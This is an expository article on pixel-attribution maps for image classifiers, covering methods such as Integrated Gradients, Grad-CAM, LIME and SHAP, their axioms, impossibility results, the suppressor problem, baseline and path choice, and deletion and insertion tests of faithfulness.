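# Evaluating pixel-attribution explanations of image classifiers: faithfulness, generalisation and stakeholder needs

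## What a pixel-attribution map is and what can be tested about it

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" and "tennis ball", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of weights that are adjusted by training on labelled examples. Given an image $x$, the network computes a class score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$.

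A pixel-attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its importance to a classifier's output. It is an attempt to explain, in part, why the image got its score, which a person cannot usefully work out from the classifier's weights. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the image. Researchers also call it a saliency map, and they call the procedure that computes it an attribution method. Most methods produce a separate map for each class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for the cat score and another for the dog score.

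Some attribution methods work on both convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs), while others work on only one. A CNN passes small filters over the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. A ViT cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens through an operation called attention. Attribution methods also define "importance" differently, so it helps to know what the numbers in each map measure.

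### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. If a class score were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would be the importance of its pixel. A real network is far from linear, but close to any one image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

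$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of each derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among each pixel's three channels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score rather than the probability. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

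A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. The pixels with the largest gradients are not always the ones that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but levels off at $x = 1$, which is called saturation. The derivative at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and the gradient attributes nothing to the network's only input.

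Gradient maps also look speckled, with high values on pixels that seem random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allow that the speckle might be faithful, since scattered pixels could really be central to a network's decision. They lean towards another explanation, which is that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times, compute the gradient map $M_c$ each time, and average:

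$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\bigl(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\bigr)$$

The SmoothGrad paper reports that maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond about 50 samples. SmoothGrad measures the average sensitivity over a small neighbourhood of images. The resulting map is cleaner but not necessarily accurate.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline image

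Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by looking at more than one point. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image $x'$, a reference that stands for missing information, usually all black. The method fades the real image in from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient at every step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by how far that pixel differs from the baseline. With $F$ for the output under study:

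$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well. The values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for this image and the output for the baseline, so the map divides that difference among the pixels.

The attribution therefore depends on the choice of baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero attribution, however the network uses it, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black ball on a white background always gets zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that every constant baseline has this defect for its own colour, and proposes averaging over many baselines drawn from a dataset instead. A black image is also out-of-distribution,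 meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for it may be unreliable. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) discusses random noise as an alternative and doubts that any one baseline suits all images.

The choice of baseline can change an attribution substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. From $(1, 0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because $x_1$ doesn't change between the baseline and the input. Both attributions are correct, since each explains the same output relative to a different baseline.

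### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave up pixel detail and worked with the feature maps of a late layer, normally the last convolutional one. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, the average derivative of the class score with respect to its values:

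$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the feature maps together in those proportions and drops the negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The map shows where in that layer the features that raise this class's score are located. The ReLU removes negative values because their positions probably belong to other classes. For the CNNs VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the image, so the map appears as soft blobs. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the feature maps are coarser than the image but tend to carry more information about the class than the gradients of single pixels do.

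Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that worked only on CNNs with one particular final layer. To use Grad-CAM on a ViT, researchers arrange the patch tokens of the last block in a grid and treat them as feature maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) does this in its benchmark of attribution methods.

### Hiding parts of the image

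All the methods so far need access to the inside of the network. A method can also treat the network as a black box by hiding part of the image, running the network again and recording how the output changes.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. An occlusion map measures how far the output falls when only one patch is hidden. If two patches carry the same evidence, such as two wheels of a car, hiding either one may change the output very little, so both will look unimportant.

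RISE hides many parts at once, at random. For this method Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over all random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\bigl[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr]$$

Here $x \odot M$ is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the mask. To estimate the average, the procedure draws on the order of thousands of masks, runs the network on every masked image, and adds up the masks, each weighted by the output it produced. To make each mask, it draws a small grid of ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. It does this instead of switching off pixels individually because scattered changes to single pixels can make a network's output erratic and the number of possible masks would be enormous. The enlarged masks have soft edges, so the interpretation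 "average output when this pixel is visible" is strictly correct only if those edges are ignored, as the derivation in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. The method then makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and finds the linear function of "patch present" and "patch absent" that best reproduces the outputs:

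$$\min_w \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - w^\top z\bigr)^2$$

Each $z$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, $x_z$ is the corresponding image, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of patches with non-zero weights (ten, in the paper's image example) keeps the explanation short. These patch weights show which patches a linear approximation of the classifier relies on near this image.

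The patches limit what such an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no combination of present and absent patches can explain the label. The segmentation also matters because the number of superpixels depends on both the image and the algorithm, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes for scanned pages.

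Shapley-based methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let the players be $d$ features (in practice, superpixels), and let $v(T)$ be the classifier's output when only the features in the set $T$ are present. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d - |T| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $T$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output on a feature's arrival, over all orders of arrival, and unlike an occlusion map it gives some credit to evidence that appears twice.

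Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network on every possible subset of superpixels. With 20 superpixels that is about a million runs, so all practical versions are approximations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the name SHAP, showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its rule-of-thumb weights $\pi(z)$ are replaced with a particular formula, which favours copies with almost none or almost all of the superpixels hidden. The meaning of "absent" remains open. Lundberg and Lee define $v(T)$ as the expected output given the visible features, then approximate it by treating the features as independent, although neighbouring patches of a photograph are far from independent.

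### Relevance propagation and attention rollout

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. It starts with the class score at the last layer and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each share again, down to the pixels. The rules for dividing vary, but all of them aim to conserve the total. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, the relevances $R$ on the two sides of every layer $\ell$ have the same sum:

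$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

The map shows how much of the score the chosen rules assign to each pixel. Researchers have since written rules for the attention layers of a ViT.

Attention rollout exists only for transformers. In each layer $\ell$, an attention matrix $A_\ell$ records how much each token draws on every other. Rollout multiplies these matrices together, after adding the identity matrix $I$ to account for the connections that carry each token forward unchanged:

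$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

A standard ViT has one extra token, the class token, from which it computes the class scores. The map is this token's row in the final matrix, and it shows which patches attention could have carried information from to reach the class token. The formula doesn't use class scores, so the map is class-agnostic, meaning it is the same for "cat" and "dog". Nishankar and colleagues could apply this method to only one of their seven transformer variants because the others lack a class token that attends to the whole image.

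### From numbers to a picture

Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of colours has a large effect on the impression a map makes, whichever method produced it. Many methods give positive and negative values, and a designer can show both or only the absolute size. A few pixels often have such extreme values that the rest of the map appears black unless the software caps them, for example at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which makes it look sharper but can also add edges from the photograph that were not in the map. Most automatic tests score the underlying array rather than the coloured picture that people see in experiments.

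### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against the true labels, but they usually have no such reference for its attribution maps. They would not need attribution methods if they already knew which pixels a trained network used for an image. The exceptions are mostly artificial cases in which researchers control the evidence.

A map can therefore look odd for several reasons. The network may rely on something odd, or the method may have misdescribed a sensible network. If the test involves altering the image, the alteration may have confused the network. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these causes, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that one can prove a method has or lacks.

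Even if no data were missing, "the pixels the network used" might not have a single meaning. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the input is $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ sets the minimum all along the path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because changing either input alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. The two methods differ even though the model is completely known and both use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective". A test can show that a map is badly wrong about a network, but it can't always identify a single correct map.

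### Faithful, plausible, robust, useful

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, and most of the pneumonia cases in its training data come from one hospital, whose technicians put a small marker in the corner of every image. The marker predicts the label, so the network learns to rely on it. A cue that works in the training data but is not what the model was meant to use is called a shortcut. Attribution maps have helped expose some shortcuts in real classifiers. In this example, suppose an attribution map highlights the marker and nothing on the lungs.

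The map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. This property is also called "fidelity" or "correctness". But the map has almost no plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would consider the right evidence, and a radiologist might well conclude that the heatmap software is broken. A second map of the same model, highlighting the lungs, would be plausible to the radiologist but unfaithful. It would also be more dangerous, because it would make a model that has learned nothing about pneumonia seem trustworthy.

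Petsiuk and colleagues note that, in ordinary photographs, a network may recognise cows by the grass or a car by the road. A map that correctly highlights the road will then score poorly when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car. They instead proposed deletion and insertion curves, which show how the network's output changes as pixels are removed from the image or restored to it.

Robustness is a separate property. A map is robust if it stays much the same when the image changes imperceptibly. This is desirable, but it does not show that the map reflects the model, because a method that highlighted the same central patch in every image, whatever the model, would be perfectly robust.

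How useful a map is depends on who is looking at it and what they have to do. The developer of the pneumonia model can act on the bright marker by removing the markers from the images and retraining. A clinician treating one patient learns at most to disregard the output, and may not learn even that without knowing that only one hospital uses the marker. Faithfulness can also make an explanation harder to use. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the whole description of the model, which nobody could read. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, add that people may not notice where one map is more correct than another, or may learn enough from an imperfect one.

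### One output or the whole model

An attribution map is a local explanation, which means it concerns one output for one image. The bright marker on one X-ray therefore does not show that the network depends on markers in general. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across images. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness overall, because features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa.

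To help users understand a model as a whole from explanations of single images, Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of images whose explanations together cover the model's main features without much repetition. Simonyan and colleagues also have a method that doesn't explain a particular image. It starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels until the score for a class is high, which produces a picture of the class as the network represents it. For spreadsheets, Shapley-based measures credit each column with a share of the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. These measures carry over poorly to pixels, since the pixel at a given position may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next. In practice, most people who draw global conclusions from attribution maps do so by looking at many of them, so the quality of their conclusions depends on which images they choose.

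### Tests with and without people

Baer and colleagues follow Doshi-Velez and Kim in dividing evaluation into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as radiologists reading scans. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as forward simulation, in which they use the model's explanations to predict its output. Functionally grounded evaluation scores the maps by computer, without participants.

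Computational tests are far more common than experiments with people, partly because such experiments take time and money. Computational tests suit questions about faithfulness and robustness, which concern the map, the model and the image. A computational score can indicate whether a map helps people only if someone has shown that the score correlates with how much maps help them.

Comparisons with human-marked regions don't fit neatly into this scheme. A computer calculates the score in seconds without participants, but annotators drew the regions beforehand, and the score measures plausibility.

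## What can be proved about attribution maps

A theorem about an attribution method holds for every image and every network that meets its assumptions, so it avoids the ambiguity of empirical tests. Sundararajan and colleagues used proofs to argue for Integrated Gradients. Other researchers have since used them to show that some common ways of reading a map are mistaken.

### The axioms

Let $A_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$, given an image $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a model output $F$. Five axioms recur in the literature:

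- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image, $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if the image differs from the baseline in one pixel only, and the output differs too, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution.
- Dummy: a pixel that has no effect on the function gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $F = aF_1 + bF_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
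- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different their weights.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity wherever the output has levelled off. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a related method that tracks how far each unit's activation departs from its baseline value, fail implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the same whatever intermediate steps the network takes. The chain rule doesn't generally hold for the finite differences that relevance propagation and DeepLIFT use in place of derivatives, so two training runs could arrive at the same function with different weights and get different maps. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and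 SHAP satisfy implementation invariance.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms. It belongs to a family called path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics about how to share a project's cost among its participants. It shows that only path methods always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Among path methods, only Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. But it is no longer unique if a method may average over several paths. Shapley values average over paths that switch features on one at a time, with one path for each possible order, and they satisfy the same axioms.

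The axioms guarantee that attributions are assigned consistently. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in output, which lets a user read each attribution as a share of that change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept such axioms as sanity checks but object that they don't define what makes an explanation correct.

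Shapley values also depend on how an absent feature is defined. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. If "absent" means replaced by an unrelated value from the dataset, $x_2$ gets no credit, because the model doesn't use it. The two features get half the credit each if "absent" means unknown and the output is estimated from the remaining features, since either feature reveals the value of the other. Both calculations satisfy Shapley's axioms, which determine how to divide the output once absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

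### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Many users take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that neither inference is safe for methods that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are the best-known examples. (For Integrated Gradients, completeness needs a condition that the original proof missed: the network must have a gradient along almost all of the line. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has none anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.)

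A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be 1 for both functions. If the input rises from 1 to 1.1, however, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.77. This is because $g$ peaks at $x = 2/3$ and is already falling at $x = 1$, but the attribution reflects only the net change from the baseline.

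The theorem extends this to many features and to almost any question about behaviour near the input. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output is rising or falling as one feature increases, and has some rule for deciding from the attributions. Call the rule's sensitivity the probability that it correctly reports "falling", and its specificity the probability that it correctly reports "rising", each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. (This sensitivity is the statistician's term and has nothing to do with the axiom.) Then, whatever the rule,

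$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin scores a half on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two models that have identical attributions but behave in opposite ways near the input. The first has the desired behaviour, say a rising line, in a small interval around the input. Outside the interval, another straight piece runs towards the baseline. Changing its slope changes the output at the baseline, so the difference $F(x) - F(x')$ can take any value. The second model has a falling line around the input, and the slope of its outer piece is chosen to give the same difference and therefore the same attributions. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because it lets the proof treat them one at a time.

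The result depends on two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the interval, as a black image almost always does. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain these bent lines, as ReLU networks are. Purely linear models don't meet this second assumption, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with a proof and an experiment. For the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and the input at 1, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true local direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature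 would raise the output, and if the output was unusually responsive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular datasets, but all five methods were near chance on the three image datasets.

In the image experiment, each question concerned only a single pixel, whose value moved by up to a tenth of its range, while a user is more likely to ask about an object or a region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

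For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient gives the right answer, which in the example is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. The method designed to fix the gradient's failure on saturated networks gives the wrong answer here. A complete attribution also depends on the baseline, which may be far from the image.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question first and then testing it directly on the model. To find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark, change the watermark's pixels at random, run the classifier each time and see whether the output moves. They prove how well this works. For one pixel that can move by up to $\delta$, with $\varepsilon$ as the smallest change in output worth detecting and $L$ as a limit on how fast the output can change, $n$ runs give no false alarms and

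$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

In their worked case, a watermark of ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90 per cent. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of pixels, and the guarantee depends on knowing $L$. Methods such as RISE also query the model with altered images and use far less computation, but nobody has proved for which questions they are reliable.

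### Adding the same function to every class score

Maps computed from class scores have a further weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the softmax depends only on differences between class scores. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears above and below the line and cancels:

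$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

The altered network gives every image exactly the same probabilities as before, so its predictions and accuracy are the same too. Its gradients are not:

$$\nabla\bigl(S_c + g\bigr) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness in the top left corner, the gradient map for every class highlights that corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a CNN trained on ordinary photographs. In the altered network, Grad-CAM maps computed from the class scores highlighted the top left corner whatever the picture, while maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

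Whether this breaks implementation invariance depends on what counts as the output. The two networks produce different scores but identical probabilities, and the probabilities decide the prediction. One remedy is to differentiate the probability, or the training loss computed from it, but the loss and its gradient are close to zero when the network is very confident, so a little noise can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a fine ripple, $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change its gradient by $m\varepsilon$ at every pixel, which is large if the ripple is fine enough. Another option is to explain the difference between two class scores, such as dog minus cat, because $g$ cancels there too.

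A corner detector would have to be added to a network deliberately, and the gradients of ordinary networks tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since a loss that depends only on the probabilities is the same for every $g$. They hypothesised that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. A gradient would then show which changes would make the image a more typical goldfish, rather than what separates goldfish from other classes.

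To test this, they trained versions of a CNN on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had an extra training objective that moved its implicit image model closer to the real data, and another had an objective that moved it further away. The first produced cleaner gradient maps that were better at identifying pixels the classifier did not need, and the second produced worse ones. The first network's maps even explained the original network better than the original's own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis and means that a gradient map can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with how the classifier distinguishes classes.

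### Credit for a pixel unrelated to the label

The next argument concerns the data as well as the model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a label $z$ that is either 1 or −1 and an image of two pixels. One contains the signal plus noise and the other contains only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

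$x_2$ alone doesn't help predict the label, but the best classifier, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$, uses it to subtract the noise and is always right. The classifier's weights are 1 and −1, so a map of the weights gives both pixels equal importance. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

For some images, the pixel that is unrelated to the label even gets the entire score. When $z = -1$ and $\eta = 1$, the pixels are $(0, 1)$. With $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ zero, because it matches the baseline, and gives $x_2$ the full score of −1. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, relevance propagation and plain gradients among the other methods that credit suppressors such as $x_2$. Pixel-removal tests don't expose the problem, because removing $x_2$ does make the classifier worse.

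Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. For example, a classifier might use a patch of plain background to correct for the lighting on an object. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a second, unaffected region to measure the noise. A map would highlight both regions, so a doctor might conclude that the healthy one is diseased, or reject a good model because it appears to use the wrong region.

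Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a feature should receive importance only if it has a statistical association with the label. An obvious objection is that the model does use $x_2$. Editing that pixel alone in the image file changes the output, so a map that gives it importance is faithful. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, but they question what "using" means when the output is independent of the feature. Their question has some force, because changing the noise at its source, for instance by altering the lighting, changes both pixels together and leaves the output unchanged.

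No attribution method can satisfy both the sensitivity axiom and the association requirement. Going from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ changes only $x_2$ and changes the output, so the axiom requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$, which the association requirement forbids. A user has to decide whether the map should describe the model's function or point to evidence about the label. Faithfulness concerns the first, but a clinician who reads a heatmap as a picture of the disease is assuming the second.

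Some methods serve people who want the second. The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the data. In the example, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to non-linear models by fitting a simple local model, as LIME does, and measuring how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training images. They use the model's output rather than the true label because using the label would explain the task instead of the model. Their method needs the training data and a way to divide every image into the same regions, which is easier for aligned brain scans than for everyday photographs.

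No one knows how often suppressors distort real maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that the effect is hard to estimate and may vary widely between applications.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

Path methods require a choice of baseline and of a path from it to the input. Even an all-zero baseline is ambiguous. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that behave identically, except that one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, so zero is black for the first and white for the second. Integrated Gradients produces different maps for the two networks with an all-zero baseline, but matching maps when the baseline is a black image.

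The path has attracted more elaborate engineering. A straight line from a black image passes through unnaturally dark pictures, on which a network's gradients may be unreliable. Several recent methods therefore use generative models, the kind of network that produces synthetic images, to find a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods usually change the baseline at the same time. To separate the effects, they write any path from a baseline $x_0$ to the image $x_1$ as a straight line plus a deviation $\xi_t$ that is zero at both ends:

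$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + \xi_t$$

Completeness means that the attributions along any path add up to $F(x_1) - F(x_0)$. This total depends on the baseline but not on the path, so changing only the path can only shift credit between pixels. In the earlier example of $F = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are single inputs that both go from 0 to 1, the straight line splits the credit equally. A path that raises $x_1$ before $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output doesn't change until $x_2$ does. If a model adds up separate contributions from each pixel, the attributions are the same for every path.

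Kavak and Wachinger also prove that a popular justification for curved paths actually supports straight ones. Some methods aim for the path of optimal transport, which turns a distribution of baselines into the distribution of images with the least total movement. With ordinary squared distance, the exact solution consists of straight lines.

Their own proposal, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, needs no generative model. It draws baselines $x_0$ of random noise, clips them to the valid range of pixel values, and averages the ordinary straight-line attributions:

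$$\Phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{IG}_i\bigl(x;\, x_0^{(m)}\bigr)$$

They compared 15 methods on ImageNet, Oxford Pets and Flowers-102, using one CNN and one transformer, with nine scores that included insertion and deletion. With 16 baselines, their method came first on seven scores and second on the other two. More informative are the comparisons that change one ingredient at a time. They used two generators, a diffusion model and a flow model called PixelDiT, and ran 48 statistical tests for each comparison:

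| Option A | Option B | A better | No difference detected | B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Curved path, PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line | Curved path, diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another image's baseline | Image's own baseline, PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Another image's baseline | Image's own baseline, diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One noise baseline, straight line | Full method, PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
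| One noise baseline, straight line | Full method, diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 noise baselines, straight lines | 16 bent paths from one noise baseline | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The curved PixelDiT path did slightly better than a straight line between the same endpoints. But a single noise baseline usually matched or beat the complete generative method, and averaging over several baselines helped much more than averaging over paths. Random noise also made a better starting point than black, even though it looks less like a photograph than a darkened photograph does, which casts doubt on the original reason for using generators.

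Kavak and Wachinger didn't test methods that follow curved paths through a generative model's compressed internal space. Their ranking also relies partly on scores computed by filling removed pixels with an average colour, so it is only as trustworthy as those scores.

### What a proof can settle

A single counterexample shows that an inference is invalid, but not how often it fails in trained networks. An impossibility theorem rules out only what it states. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can conclude from Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but both methods satisfy the axioms in question.

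*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that requirements for ranking features can conflict, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. A ranking must then change from model to model, be wrong about some models, or leave those features unranked. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so faithful maps of the same photograph may differ between two equally accurate classifiers. That difference is not by itself evidence that the attribution method has failed.

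Researchers also can't use proofs to decide which question an attribution map should answer. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin by asking what users need to know, turn that into a formal definition, and only then design a method and analyse it. Most questions that people use heatmaps to answer have no such definition yet, so researchers have had to rely on experiments.

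## Removing pixels and measuring the change in the score

Proofs concern attribution methods in general. To test whether a particular map is faithful to a particular network, researchers most often remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls. If the map correctly identifies what the output depends on, the output should fall steeply. The test doesn't require knowing the correct map in advance, but finding a way to remove pixels from an image has proved difficult.

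### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues sorts the pixels by their values in the map and removes them a few at a time, highest first. In the notation of Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, let $I$ be the image, $I_0$ a reference image (black, grey or blurred) that supplies the filling, and $M^{(k)}$ a mask that equals 1 on the $k$ highest-ranked of the $N$ pixels and 0 elsewhere. Then

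$$I^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = I \odot (1 - M^{(k)}) + I_0 \odot M^{(k)}, \qquad \text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(I^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\bigr)_t$$

where $f(\cdot)_t$ is the probability of the class under study. A low area means that the output fell early, which counts in the map's favour. The insertion test starts from $I_0$ and restores the pixels of the image, again highest first, so a high area is better. Both areas depend only on the order of the pixels. Doubling every value in a map changes neither.

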